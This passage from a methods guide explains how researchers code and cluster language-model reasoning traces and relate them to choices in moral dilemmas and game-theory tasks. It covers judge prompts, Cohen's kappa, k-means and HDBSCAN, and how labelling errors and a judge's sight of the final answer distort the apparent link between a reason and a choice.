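A model can mention a reason without using it, and it can use several reasons while relying mainly on one. Blandfort and colleagues built this distinction into their judge prompt. For each of the 17 reasons, the judge picks one of three labels:

- *Not mentioned*: the reason does not appear in the trace.
- *Mentioned but not acted on*: the model brings the reason up, but dismisses it or never clearly commits to it.
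- *Mentioned and acted on*: the model claims to base its decision on the reason.

The judge also names one *primary rationale*, the reason that does most to drive the decision.

These labels can give very different results for the same traces. Duty came up in about half of DeepSeek's DailyDilemmas traces but was the primary rationale in only about 14% of those without an added cue. Someone who counted mentions would conclude that duty matters to half of the decisions. The primary rationale is usually the better label for relating reasons to choices. It also puts each trace on exactly one path, as the path–choice identity requires.

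"Acted on" refers only to what the model claims, and the judge prompt requires the label even when the model's choice contradicts the reason. In the rescue task, some traces ended with the model saving the smaller group, although the other group had at least two more people. With no added cue in the prompt, 38 of these traces gave "save more lives" as the primary rationale. DeepSeek wrote 36 of them, and it seems to have confused the two options, arguing for one and then choosing the other.

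A separate judge prompt covered cues that the researchers had added to the question, such as a sentence about a survey in which people preferred to save men. The judge labelled whether the model followed the cue, claimed to ignore it, argued against it, mentioned it without deciding whether to follow it, or didn't mention it. A single label for "mentions the survey" would have grouped traces that followed the cue with traces that argued against it. Choices tended to shift towards the cue when most traces for a comparison followed it, but the median shift was zero when most argued against it.

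The researchers sampled each comparison eight times, four with each order of the options, and gave the judge reasoning traces. Their design is therefore close to the whole-trace sampling in the previous section. However, the judge prompt includes the option the model chose, which could exaggerate the link between reasons and choices. If a trace gives two reasons equal weight, the judge may name the one that fits the choice as primary. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving the choice out of the judge prompt and deleting the sentence in the trace that states it.

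### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check their labels by having two coders label the same texts. The share of texts the coders agree on is easy to calculate but can be misleading, because two coders who both give almost every text the same label will agree most of the time, even if they choose at random which texts get that label.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

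Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each used the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In an invented example, two judges label 100 traces for the reasons "mentions the payoffs" and "argues from symmetry". Nearly every trace contains the first reason, and about half contain the second.

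| | Mentions the payoffs | Argues from symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges mark it present | 85 | 43 |
| Both judges mark it absent | 1 | 43 |
| Only judge A marks it present | 7 | 7 |
| Only judge B marks it present | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 85.3% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0.72 |

Each judge marks the payoffs as present in 92 traces. By chance, both would mark them present 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time and absent 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time, so they would agree 85.28% of the time. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528), or about 0.05. The low value reflects a real problem, because the judges agreed on only one of the 15 traces where at least one of them marked the payoffs absent. A researcher could not rely on these labels to compare traces with and without this reason.

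Published figures show a milder version of the same effect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran seven tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play several rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against simple programs such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. At every move, the model was prompted for its reasoning and then a one-letter choice. This produced 31,949 rationales, and a Gemini model and a Claude model each coded a random sample of 3,195.

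The judges labelled each rationale's references to the *time horizon* (how soon the match might end) as explicit, implicit or absent. They also labelled whether the model formed a hypothesis about its opponent (*opponent modelling*). They agreed on 84.0% of the horizon labels and 86.6% of the opponent-modelling labels, but kappa was higher for the horizon labels (0.75 against 0.60).

The difference comes from chance agreement. For the horizon labels, the reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 35%. For opponent modelling, Gemini answered "yes" for 73.0% of rationales and Claude for 85.5%, so they would agree by chance about 66% of the time.

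In almost all the disagreements about opponent modelling, Claude answered "yes" and Gemini answered "no". This happened in about 13% of the rationales, and the reverse in less than 1%. Payne and Alloui-Cros read some of these cases and found that the judges were using different definitions. Gemini answered "yes" only when a rationale contained an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent was playing Tit for Tat. Claude counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's earlier moves. A clearer definition might have resolved this, but relabelling more rationales would not have.

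Kappa measures only whether coders agree. If two judge models misapply a definition in the same way, they can reach a kappa of 1 with wrong labels, which distort any later comparison with the studied model's choices.

Similar averages are even weaker evidence of reliable labels. Kasat and colleagues compared three judge models, which assigned mean Kohlberg stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. But if one judge put half the responses at stage 5 and the rest at stage 6, and another did the reverse, their means would match even though they disagreed on every response.

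### When the situation affects both the reason and the choice

Once the labels are reliable, a researcher can cross-tabulate them with choices. In the tournaments, each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Another tournament used 10% and kept adding a player that moved at random. The table shows how often Google's Gemini models cooperated, using only rationales on which the two judges agreed.

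| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation when the rationale mentions the horizon | Cooperation when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2% of 696 | 85.3% of 381 |
| 25% | 62.5% of 120 | 81.6% of 98 |
| 75% | 0.7% of 146 | 0% of 2 |
| 10%, with random players added | 93.4% of 213 | 13.6% of 22 |

Across all four rows, Gemini cooperated 75% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 81% when it didn't. In the 75% row, where a match was likely to end at once, it almost always mentioned the horizon and almost always defected. Without that row, it cooperated 86% of the time with a mention and 81% without. The prompt could have caused both the mentions and the defections, as with the similarity score in the study by Kundu and colleagues, so the pooled rates don't show that thinking about the horizon makes Gemini defect.

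Even a single row mixes different situations. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not plan to repeat any question, and after the first move each prompt contained the history of its own match. The 22 rationales in the bottom row that don't mention the horizon might come mainly from matches against an opponent that kept defecting, in which case that history would explain the low cooperation rate.

The horizon code also records a topic, which the models used differently. One OpenAI rationale mentions the 75% chance that the game will end, then recommends cooperation because it could "foster trust". The judge correctly marks a mention of the horizon, but the recommendation is based on the hope of building trust.

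Comparisons between models have a related problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players in the group. With all seven in one group, a player got back only about 0.23 of a token for each one contributed, so each player earned the most by keeping everything, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

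Average contributions ranged from 18.7 tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained to reason before answering, to 5.4 for the reasoning model o1-mini. The prompts asked the models to justify each decision in words, and the researchers sorted this reasoning into 15 strategies in four groups. The researchers associated successful cooperation with reasoning about the common good, and failure with efforts to maximise the player's own payoff.

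This result shows that the models differ, but it does not establish that a given model contributes more in the runs where it reasons about the common good, because Llama and o1-mini differ in much besides the reasons they give. o1-mini's justification is also a separate text from the reasoning that comes before its answer. The rounds are not repeated samples of one question either, since each player saw its own decisions and reasoning from the previous five rounds and could reuse an earlier justification.

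### The same kind of reasoning with different actions

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six moral dilemmas in three prompt formats and collected three responses for each combination, which is too few to estimate a choice rate. The judges coded responses in which the models stated and explained their decisions, so the results concern explanations rather than separate reasoning traces.

Across all responses, the stage of reasoning was fairly strongly associated with the action. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.61. But the stage did not determine the action. About 86% of responses were at stage 5 or 6, and from stage 5 to stage 6 the share of rule-breaking actions rose for some models and fell for others.

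The dilemma had a much clearer effect. Nearly all responses broke the rule in the trolley problem, the stolen food dilemma and the broken promise dilemma, while nearly all followed it in the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. To find out whether the stage matters, a researcher would therefore have to compare responses within each dilemma, but the actions barely vary in four of the six.

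Kasat and colleagues interpret some of the mismatches as a failure of logic. In several models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, they found high-stage justifications for actions that fit lower stages better, a pattern they call *moral decoupling*. This interpretation assumes that particular actions belong to each stage. In one chart, for example, they treat rule-breaking as the expected result of high-stage reasoning. But a principle such as respect for persons can justify breaking a rule by stealing food for someone who is starving, and it can also justify following a rule by telling a patient the truth, so a high-stage argument for following a rule may be coherent.

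To find real contradictions, a judge would need to check whether the argument in each trace supports the action taken. In 38 rescue traces, the model favoured saving more lives and then saved fewer. These are such contradictions, and the code that identifies them refers to an argument that clearly supports one action.

### From a table of reasons to a claim about causes

A table of codes and choices can show which reasons accompany which choices, but how well it does so depends partly on how the researcher selected the texts. Among the rescue traces in which a model saved the smaller group with no added cue, 28% gave remaining years of life as the primary rationale. This percentage doesn't measure how often models that gave that rationale saved the smaller group, and the same limit applies to the sample that Foster read by hand.

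The definition of a code can also create part of the association between that code and a decision. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of the rationales with opponent modelling and in none of the roughly 23 without it. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as compelling evidence that thinking about the opponent matters to the models' strategy. But they count "they defected, so I will defect" as a simple form of opponent modelling. A model can hardly justify retaliation without mentioning the defection, but it can justify cooperation by citing only long-term gains. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if opponent modelling had no effect on the move.

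Payne and Alloui-Cros go further and argue that the model reaches its decision by writing the rationale. They point out that the rationale comes before the move, and argue that rationales written only to justify a decision already made should not vary so systematically. The rationale could influence the move, since it comes first. The systematic variation is weaker evidence, because a model that settled on its move first would also justify defection and cooperation differently.

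Their more interesting evidence comes from rationales that contain mistakes. In the 75% condition, only one of the 146 coded Gemini rationales that mention the horizon ends in cooperation. In it, Gemini calculates that the match will last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and concludes that a match of that length makes cooperation worthwhile. In another case, just after its opponent has defected, an OpenAI model writes that both players have cooperated throughout, and it cooperates again. Both moves fit the mistaken text better than the actual situation.

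These cases are what we would expect if the text guides the move, but it's also possible that a model already inclined to cooperate is more likely to make an error that favours cooperation. OpenAI's newer model cooperated after 18.5% of the defections it suffered in the 25% condition, so the second case could be one of those instances of cooperation, with an inaccurate justification added. Coding more rationales would not separate the two explanations. To separate them, a researcher could correct Gemini's four rounds to 1.33, let the model continue many times from there, and compare its defection rate with the rate in continuations from the uncorrected text.

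## Grouping traces by similarity without a fixed list

A fixed list of codes misses any reason that isn't on it, as Blandfort and colleagues found with everyday dilemmas. *Clustering* doesn't use a list. An algorithm groups similar texts, and the researcher then reads each group to see what its members share. This can reveal a kind of reasoning that nobody expected, but the algorithm may instead group texts by length, vocabulary or subject.

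### Choosing the unit and cleaning the text

A researcher can cluster whole traces, reasoning steps or single sentences. A cluster of whole traces can serve directly as a reasoning path, since each trace falls into one cluster. But a long trace may contain a restatement of the question, three attempted arguments and some arithmetic checks, and clustering it as one item makes the differences between traces harder to see.

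Sentences are more uniform. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a compromise between tokens, which are too fine, and paragraphs, which are too coarse. The paper assumes that one to three categories describe each sentence. But the sentences in a trace fall into many clusters, so the researcher still needs a rule for assigning the whole trace to one path, such as using the cluster of the sentence that gives the deciding reason.

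Traces also contain repeated steps. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), 10.8% of the steps belonged to a set of repeats within one trace. The paper merges each set into a single step, so a trace that contains the dominance argument five times counts once.

Next, the researcher removes whatever should not affect the grouping. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, deletes the final answer from each trace before clustering. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, a researcher would delete the sentence that states the choice, replace "cooperate", "defect" and any option letters with neutral placeholders, and remove names and passages copied from the question.

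Heavier rewriting can lose information. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short moral scenarios, 50 for each of six actions. They had language models reduce each scenario to its central action, such as "to euthanize", and then clustered the results. They compared the clusters with the six known groups using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of texts belongs together. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, and it is 1 for identical groupings. The index was 0.98 for the original scenarios and ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 for the rewritten ones, depending on the model and the prompt. The scenarios had a very uniform style, and they expect rewriting to help more with varied text.

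### Turning text into vectors

An *embedding model* converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Researchers often scale every vector to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors is then twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs in the same order.

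Some researchers use the studied model's internal activations instead of a separate embedding model. This requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### Three clustering algorithms

*K-means* needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It starts with k points as centres, often chosen at random, and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts, reassigns the texts, and repeats these two steps until no text changes group.

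*Hierarchical clustering* starts with each text in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. *The Illusion of Diversity* uses average linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the average distance over all pairs with one text from each group. The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at a chosen distance or number of groups.

HDBSCAN finds regions where texts lie close together, separated by emptier space. The researcher sets a minimum group size, and the algorithm determines the number of groups. It leaves texts in the emptier regions unassigned. In a study of choices, the unassigned traces need a residual path, or the path shares won't add up to 100%.

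For the first two methods, researchers often choose the number of groups, k, using the *silhouette score*. For each text, a is the average distance to the other texts in its group, and b is the average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The text's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A text with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, while a text midway between two groups scores about 0. Researchers try several values of k and keep the one with the highest average score.

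The score can give the wrong number of groups. In 15 tests on the scenarios from Morlat and colleagues, it gave between 7 and 14 groups when there were six actions. Most of the extra groups were subdivisions of a single action. A few extra groups do little harm, because the researcher can read them and merge, for example, two versions of the dominance argument. Having too few groups is worse, because dominance and symmetry arguments may end up in the same group, and no later step would reveal it.

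### How published systems group reasoning

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) cluster descriptions of reasoning instead of the traces themselves. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) They had GPT-4o read responses from three reasoning models and propose contrasts, such as top-down against bottom-up analysis. This produced 4,057 heavily overlapping contrasts. They embedded each contrast, merged similar ones by hierarchical clustering, and used the silhouette score to settle on six groups. They represented each group by its *medoid*, the member closest to all the others, because an average of vectors is not readable text. GPT-4o then wrote a rubric describing the two sides of each of the six contrasts and assigned every response to one side.

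The written rubrics are the most useful part for studying decisions, since a researcher can apply them to new traces without clustering again. *The CoT Encyclopedia* also reports how often responses on each side of a contrast were correct or safe, and these rates have the same form as the choice rate given a path. But each trace gets six two-way labels, which allow 64 combinations, instead of a single path. The contrasts also describe styles of reasoning, so the dominance and symmetry arguments could fall on the same side of all six. Running the whole procedure on decision traces might produce more relevant contrasts, since on safety tests it produced one between preventing risks and engaging with them.

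Venhoff and colleagues built sentence taxonomies for nine reasoning models. They averaged each model's activations over a sentence and trained a small *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a limited set of directions and describes each sentence with only a few of them. To name a category, they gave a language model the 100 sentences that matched it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same category. They then had a language model score each taxonomy on whether the model could sort sentences correctly using only the category names and descriptions, how confident it was, and how much the categories overlapped. Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at 10 to 20, and the final taxonomies have 5 to 15.

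Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used k-means to cluster reasoning steps, with the number of groups fixed at five, and calculated how often a step in one group follows a step in another. They named the groups by hand, and such names need checking. For example, on everyday social questions, the group called "Answer Synthesis" is described as matching options to the context, and it comes third in the typical trace, before "Scenario Description" in fourth.

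*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) applied HDBSCAN to every sentence in 1,000 solutions by GPT-3.5 Turbo to school arithmetic problems, then calculated the percentage of sentences in each cluster that came from a correct solution. Overall, 84.9% of the solutions were correct. The percentage was 100% for a cluster about calculating total costs and 0% for a cluster of 11 sentences about combinations with restrictions.

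The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts sentences, not solutions. At the average failure rate, the chance that all 11 sentences would come from failed solutions is about one in a billion if they came from 11 unrelated solutions, but 15% if they all came from one. The cluster names also describe types of problem, so a low success rate may only mean that the problem was hard. Counting each trace once per cluster and comparing traces that answer the same question would avoid both issues.

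Other researchers merge many traces into a graph. *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024) treats each trace as a walk through a hidden graph and clusters similar states to recover the graph's nodes. *ChainPrune* (2026) lays out the shortest trace as a chain of steps, then adds the others one at a time. Steps with similar embeddings share a node, and a trace that matches nothing becomes a new branch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) merges partial traces whose averaged step embeddings are close.

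A graph keeps the order of the steps, which is lost in a table of path shares. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a graph could show how many traces state the dominance argument and then turn to symmetry, as Kimi's first two printed traces did. But merging traces at a shared sentence can hide that they reached it for different reasons. For example, "She will reason as I do" can be a premise in one trace and a claim about to be rejected in another.

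Another approach is to summarise each trace before grouping. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) uses a language model to summarise the strategy of each solution to a competition problem in one or two sentences. The model is instructed to ignore notation, arithmetic and writing style, to leave out whether the answer is right, and to describe only the approach the solution finally settles on. That last instruction would help with traces like Kimi's. A second model then groups the summaries. When the researchers repeated the grouping with a different model, the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.72 on average. Both models grouped the same summaries, so this figure does not reflect errors in the summaries.

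### Without a correct answer

Few of these systems have been applied to decisions like the one in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Parupudi and the summarising studies used mathematics problems. *The CoT Encyclopedia* and Venhoff and colleagues used mostly general benchmarks with answer keys. The social questions in Yu and colleagues are the closest in subject, but they also have answer keys. A later section covers a study of résumé screening that used 32 clusters.

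In mathematics, researchers can compare only correct solutions, which all end in the same answer, so differences in the answer can't determine the clusters. This filter doesn't work for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because traces end in different choices and the purpose is to relate the clusters to those choices. Each cluster has a choice rate instead of a success rate, and a 90% defection rate doesn't make a cluster good or bad.

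The argument and the answer are also harder to separate than in mathematics, where algebra and geometry can lead to the same number. The first line of the dominance argument already points towards defection, so deleting the final sentence removes less of the answer.

### Clusters that follow wording, length or topic

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether embedding distance reflects the approach a solution takes. They are a different team from the one behind *The CoT Encyclopedia*. They collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Two people with engineering degrees judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs.

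Embedding distance often disagreed with the human labels, partly because correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach (median word overlap was 61%), which obscures the part that differs. Small changes in phrasing or notation were also enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. A language model that grouped the solutions directly did better, matching the human labels on 85% of pairs, and on all but 2 of the 64 where both people had agreed.

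Clustering may also miss a distinction that is present in the vectors if other differences between them are larger. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines a model's activations on moral content using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care and fairness. A classifier trained on labelled examples could separate the types almost perfectly, but clusters of the same activations barely matched them, with an agreement score of at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The silhouette scores were only 0.06 to 0.08, which suggests that the data had no clear groups, but k-means returns k groups regardless. So symmetry reasoning may still be common in the traces even if clustering doesn't group them by it.

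Researchers can easily compare the average length of traces across clusters and check whether one prompt variant supplies most of a cluster. They can also have a model reword a sample of traces without changing the argument, then assign the new versions to the existing clusters. If many of them move to a different cluster, the clusters depend on phrasing. Grouping short summaries instead of full traces removes much of the variation in style and length, but the results then depend on the model that writes the summaries.

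### Clusters that restate the choice

If the traces in one cluster always defect and those in another always cooperate, the clusters may reflect two different arguments, or only phrases left in the text that state the choice, such as "so I'll take the extra $1,000".

One precaution is to withhold the choice made in each trace from every stage until the clusters are final. In *FlowBalance*, Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) do this with correctness. A language model groups anonymous strategy summaries, and the researchers add the right and wrong marks afterwards. For decisions, the summary prompt would have to ask for the reason without the option it supports, because a summary such as "cooperates since the twin will match" contains the choice.

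A useful test is to cluster the defecting and cooperating traces separately. If both sets contain a recognisable group of traces that argue from dominance, that argument can accompany either choice. If the groups in the two sets have nothing in common, the researcher should read them closely before treating them as paths to a decision.

### Results that change with the random seed

K-means can produce different groups from different starting centres. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high, with k = 2. If the starting centres are on the left and right, the algorithm pairs the points on each short side, and the squared distances to the centres add up to 9. If the centres start at the top and bottom, it pairs the points on each long side, and the total is 16. The second grouping is worse, but every point is already nearest to its own group's centre, so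 the algorithm stops.

Morlat and colleagues met this problem in their data on moral scenarios. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral on the actions described, then clustered the scenarios for each action by how the answers divided. They report that the k-means assignments changed considerably with the *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting point. They show two runs on the same scenarios but don't measure how much the groups usually change. Their data were also human judgements, not reasoning traces, so the result is a reason for caution about k-means more than an estimate of how much groups of traces would change.

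K-means can group the same traces differently depending on its starting points, so researchers usually run it from many starting points and keep the grouping with the smallest total distance. They should also report how much the runs differ. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in another, and researchers have to match the clusters before comparing them. The adjusted Rand index avoids this step because it only uses whether each pair of traces shares a cluster in each run.

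Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their autoencoders with five seeds and matched the categories between each pair of runs. On average, 93.3% of the categories had a close counterpart, compared with about 30% in earlier work on much larger autoencoders. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) uses a stricter design, which formed four clusters from one model's traces, repeated this from 50 random starts, and applied each version to 251 traces from a different model. The same cluster was the largest in 42 of the 50 runs, so someone who ran k-means only once would have had about a one in six chance of getting a different largest cluster.

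Hierarchical clustering has no random start, but leaving out a few traces can change the early merges and all the later ones. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the traces tests for this. A stable result can still be wrong. For example, clusters based on trace length would probably pass all of these tests.

### New traces and blind sorting

Clustering creates differences between groups, so a test on the same data will find them. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve and uses k-means to split them into two groups. The split falls near the middle, and the two averages end up about 1.6 standard deviations apart. An ordinary t-test, where anything above 2 counts as significant, gives a t-statistic of about 13, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution. The same problem arises when a researcher clusters traces by embedding and then tests whether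 the clusters differ in tone or vocabulary.

Comparing choices between clusters is more reliable if the choices did not influence the grouping. The comparison becomes unreliable when the clustered text still contains hints of the choice, or when the researcher tries several values of k, the number of clusters, and keeps the one with the largest gap in defection rates.

*The CoT Encyclopedia* shows a milder form of the problem. GPT-4o seems to have proposed its six contrasts after reading the same responses that the team then used to compare models. Differences between models reached an effect size of 0.4 on these contrasts, compared with about 0.1 on four behaviours from earlier work. The team concludes that its method is more sensitive, but part of the advantage may not carry over to responses GPT-4o had not read.

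The researcher should divide the traces into two halves before looking at them. The researcher forms and names the clusters on one half, writes a definition of each, and doesn't change them afterwards. Each trace in the other half is assigned to the nearest cluster centre, or a judge model assigns it using the definitions. Only this second half is used in the comparison with choices. Sentences from the same trace are not independent, so they must stay in the same half. To compare two wordings, the researcher should cluster equal numbers of traces from both together, because a larger sample tends to contain more kinds of reasoning. *The Illusion of Diversity* does this for two training methods, drawing eight correct solutions per method for each problem and averaging over 10,000 draws.

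People can check whether the groups mean anything, provided they don't see the group labels before judging. Annotators for *The CoT Encyclopedia* saw the finished labels and judged them reasonable 92–97% of the time. But it is easy to agree with a plausible label, and only one annotator judged each of the 100 responses. Lee and colleagues' pairs of solutions are a better example to follow. The researcher shows annotators two traces with the choices and cluster names removed, asks whether they make the same argument, and compares the answers with the clusters. Two people should judge every pair, because if they agree with each other only 80% of the time, a clustering that agrees with them 80% of the time is about as good as can be expected.

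## How labelling errors change the apparent link between path and choice

Any method of assigning traces to paths, whether a keyword rule, a judge model or a clustering algorithm, will mislabel some of them. Sampling more traces doesn't reduce the proportion of wrong labels, so the estimated link between path and choice becomes more precise but settles on a wrong value.

### Random errors make the gap smaller

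Suppose a model's traces follow path A 40% of the time. Choice X follows 80% of the traces on path A and 30% of the rest, a gap of 50 points. A judge model labels the traces and is right 85% of the time, both on traces that follow path A and on those that don't, and its errors have nothing to do with the choice. For 1,000 traces the expected counts are:

| | Traces | Ending in X | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
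| Truly on path A | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Truly on another path | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Labelled A | 430 | 299 | 69.5% |
| Labelled as another path | 570 | 201 | 35.3% |

The apparent gap is now about 34 points. The judge has put 90 traces from other paths into group A and 60 traces from path A into the other group, and this mixing brings the two groups' choice rates closer together. The 95% confidence interval for the apparent gap runs from about 28 to 40 points with 1,000 traces and narrows to 33.7 to 34.9 with 100,000. Both intervals exclude the true gap, the narrower one more clearly.

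For errors of this kind there is a simple rule:

apparent gap = true gap × (share of "A" labels that are right + share of "other" labels that are right − 1)

In this example, the apparent gap is 50 × (0.791 + 0.895 − 1), or 34.3 points. The gap shrinks most for rare paths. If only 5% of traces followed path A, the same judge would be right about only 23% of the traces it labelled A, and the 50-point gap would look like 11 points. A researcher might then dismiss a rare argument that is strongly associated with the choice.

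### Errors that follow the choice can create a gap

In the next example, path and choice are unrelated. Half of 1,000 traces follow path A, and half of the traces on each path end in choice X. But the judge can read the final answer, and it associates path A with X, as a judge might associate symmetry with cooperation.

| True path and choice | Traces | Labelling rate for A | Labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|
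| Path A, ends in X | 250 | 0.9 | 225 |
| Path A, ends in Y | 250 | 0.7 | 175 |
| Another path, ends in X | 250 | 0.3 | 75 |
| Another path, ends in Y | 250 | 0.1 | 25 |

The judge labels 500 traces A, and 300 of them end in X. Of the remaining 500 traces, 200 end in X. The rates of choosing X are therefore 60% and 40%, so there appears to be a gap of 20 points when the true gap is zero.

The usual checks would not catch this, because the judge labels about 80% of the traces correctly, estimates the path share exactly, and has a respectable Cohen's kappa of 0.6 against the true labels. An equally accurate judge that ignored the choice would have found no gap.

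The two kinds of error can also cancel out. In the first example, where the true gap is 50 points, these four labelling rates give an apparent gap of 49.5. So a judge that happens to reproduce a known result on one question may still produce a false result on another.

The judge's error rates can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Suppose 40% of traces use symmetry reasoning under each of two wordings of the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the judge detects 85% of those traces under both. The second wording stresses that the other player is an exact copy, and many traces repeat that phrase without making the symmetry argument, so the judge mislabels some of them. If its false-positive rate is 5% under the first wording and 25% under the second, the apparent share of symmetry reasoning rises from 37% to 49%.

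In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews by hand. The models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, and some effects estimated from their labels differed greatly from those estimated from the expert labels. These models are old, but a better model can still make errors of this type.

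### How much the final answer influences a judge

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how a reference answer affects error labels when the reasoning is held fixed. They asked judge models to find errors in step-by-step solutions to hard physics problems, and gave them a reference answer described as known to be correct. For 82 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, they replaced the true reference with that wrong answer. Seven judges then reported an error 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference had located the first error exactly, but in 98 of these it passed the solution when given the false reference.

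The reverse change made judges find faults that weren't there. When 50 sound solutions came with false reference answers, reports of an error rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the reasoning, which hadn't changed.

A judge that trusts a certified answer has some reason to suspect a solution that contradicts it, so part of this effect is sensible. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used no reference answer. They spoiled the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems, for example by shuffling the steps or removing one, but kept the correct final answer. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, graded 83% of these solutions as flawed, and GPT 5 only 52%. For each of four open-weight models, they then took flawed solutions that the model had approved and changed the final answer by one, which flipped between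 50% and 87% of the verdicts. The reasoning was just as flawed before the change, so those approvals had depended on the answer.

People did better relative to their own ability. The 195 participants solved 81% of the problems and graded 75% of the spoiled solutions correctly. But the same influence may also affect human labels. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, whether the answer was right predicted almost perfectly whether experts judged the reasoning sound (0.974 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This could simply mean that sound reasoning usually led to right answers.

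All three studies concern whether reasoning is sound, whereas a judge in a study of decisions has to identify which argument a trace makes. The studies make it plausible that such a judge would lean towards the label that matches the trace's final choice, but they do not show how large the lean would be. A researcher can measure it by adapting the test from Yeadon and colleagues. The judge labels each trace twice, once with its real closing sentence and once with that sentence changed to give the other option, and the researcher counts how often the label changes. Some altered traces will be incoherent, so the count is probably an upper estimate.

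### Hiding the answer

The obvious remedy is to hide the answer from the judge, but some studies hide only part of the information. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three judges labelled every sentence of a trace without being told which model wrote it, how hard the problem was or whether the answer was correct. But they read the full trace, so they could see any conclusion it stated.

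Deleting the last sentence is rarely enough, because in many traces the conclusion appears long before the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) stopped models at successive steps and measured the probability of the final answer. The probability typically jumped after a single step and then hardly moved, although the model often went on hedging and checking. Stopping at the jump cut up to 55% of the trace with little loss of accuracy, so a large part of a trace may be written after the answer is settled and possibly stated.

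A researcher could cut each trace just before the model commits to an answer. The judge prompt in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) could be adapted to find that point. Numbered markers follow certain sentences, and the judge lists the markers at which the model commits. A second judge could then label only the text before the first listed marker.

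The judge needs the end of a trace to code the consideration that the decision finally rests on. In some traces, Kimi raises the dominance argument but decides on other grounds. If Kimi favoured defecting while discussing dominance, cutting the trace there would leave only the argument it went on to reject. Removing the end may therefore reduce the judge's lean but increase its ordinary errors, so the labels would understate a real gap instead of showing one that doesn't exist.

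The argument itself can also reveal the answer, so it is sensible to label the traces both whole and cut, and to report the gap from each. If the two gaps differ a lot, only labels from careful human readers can settle which is more accurate.

### The "LLM hacking" study

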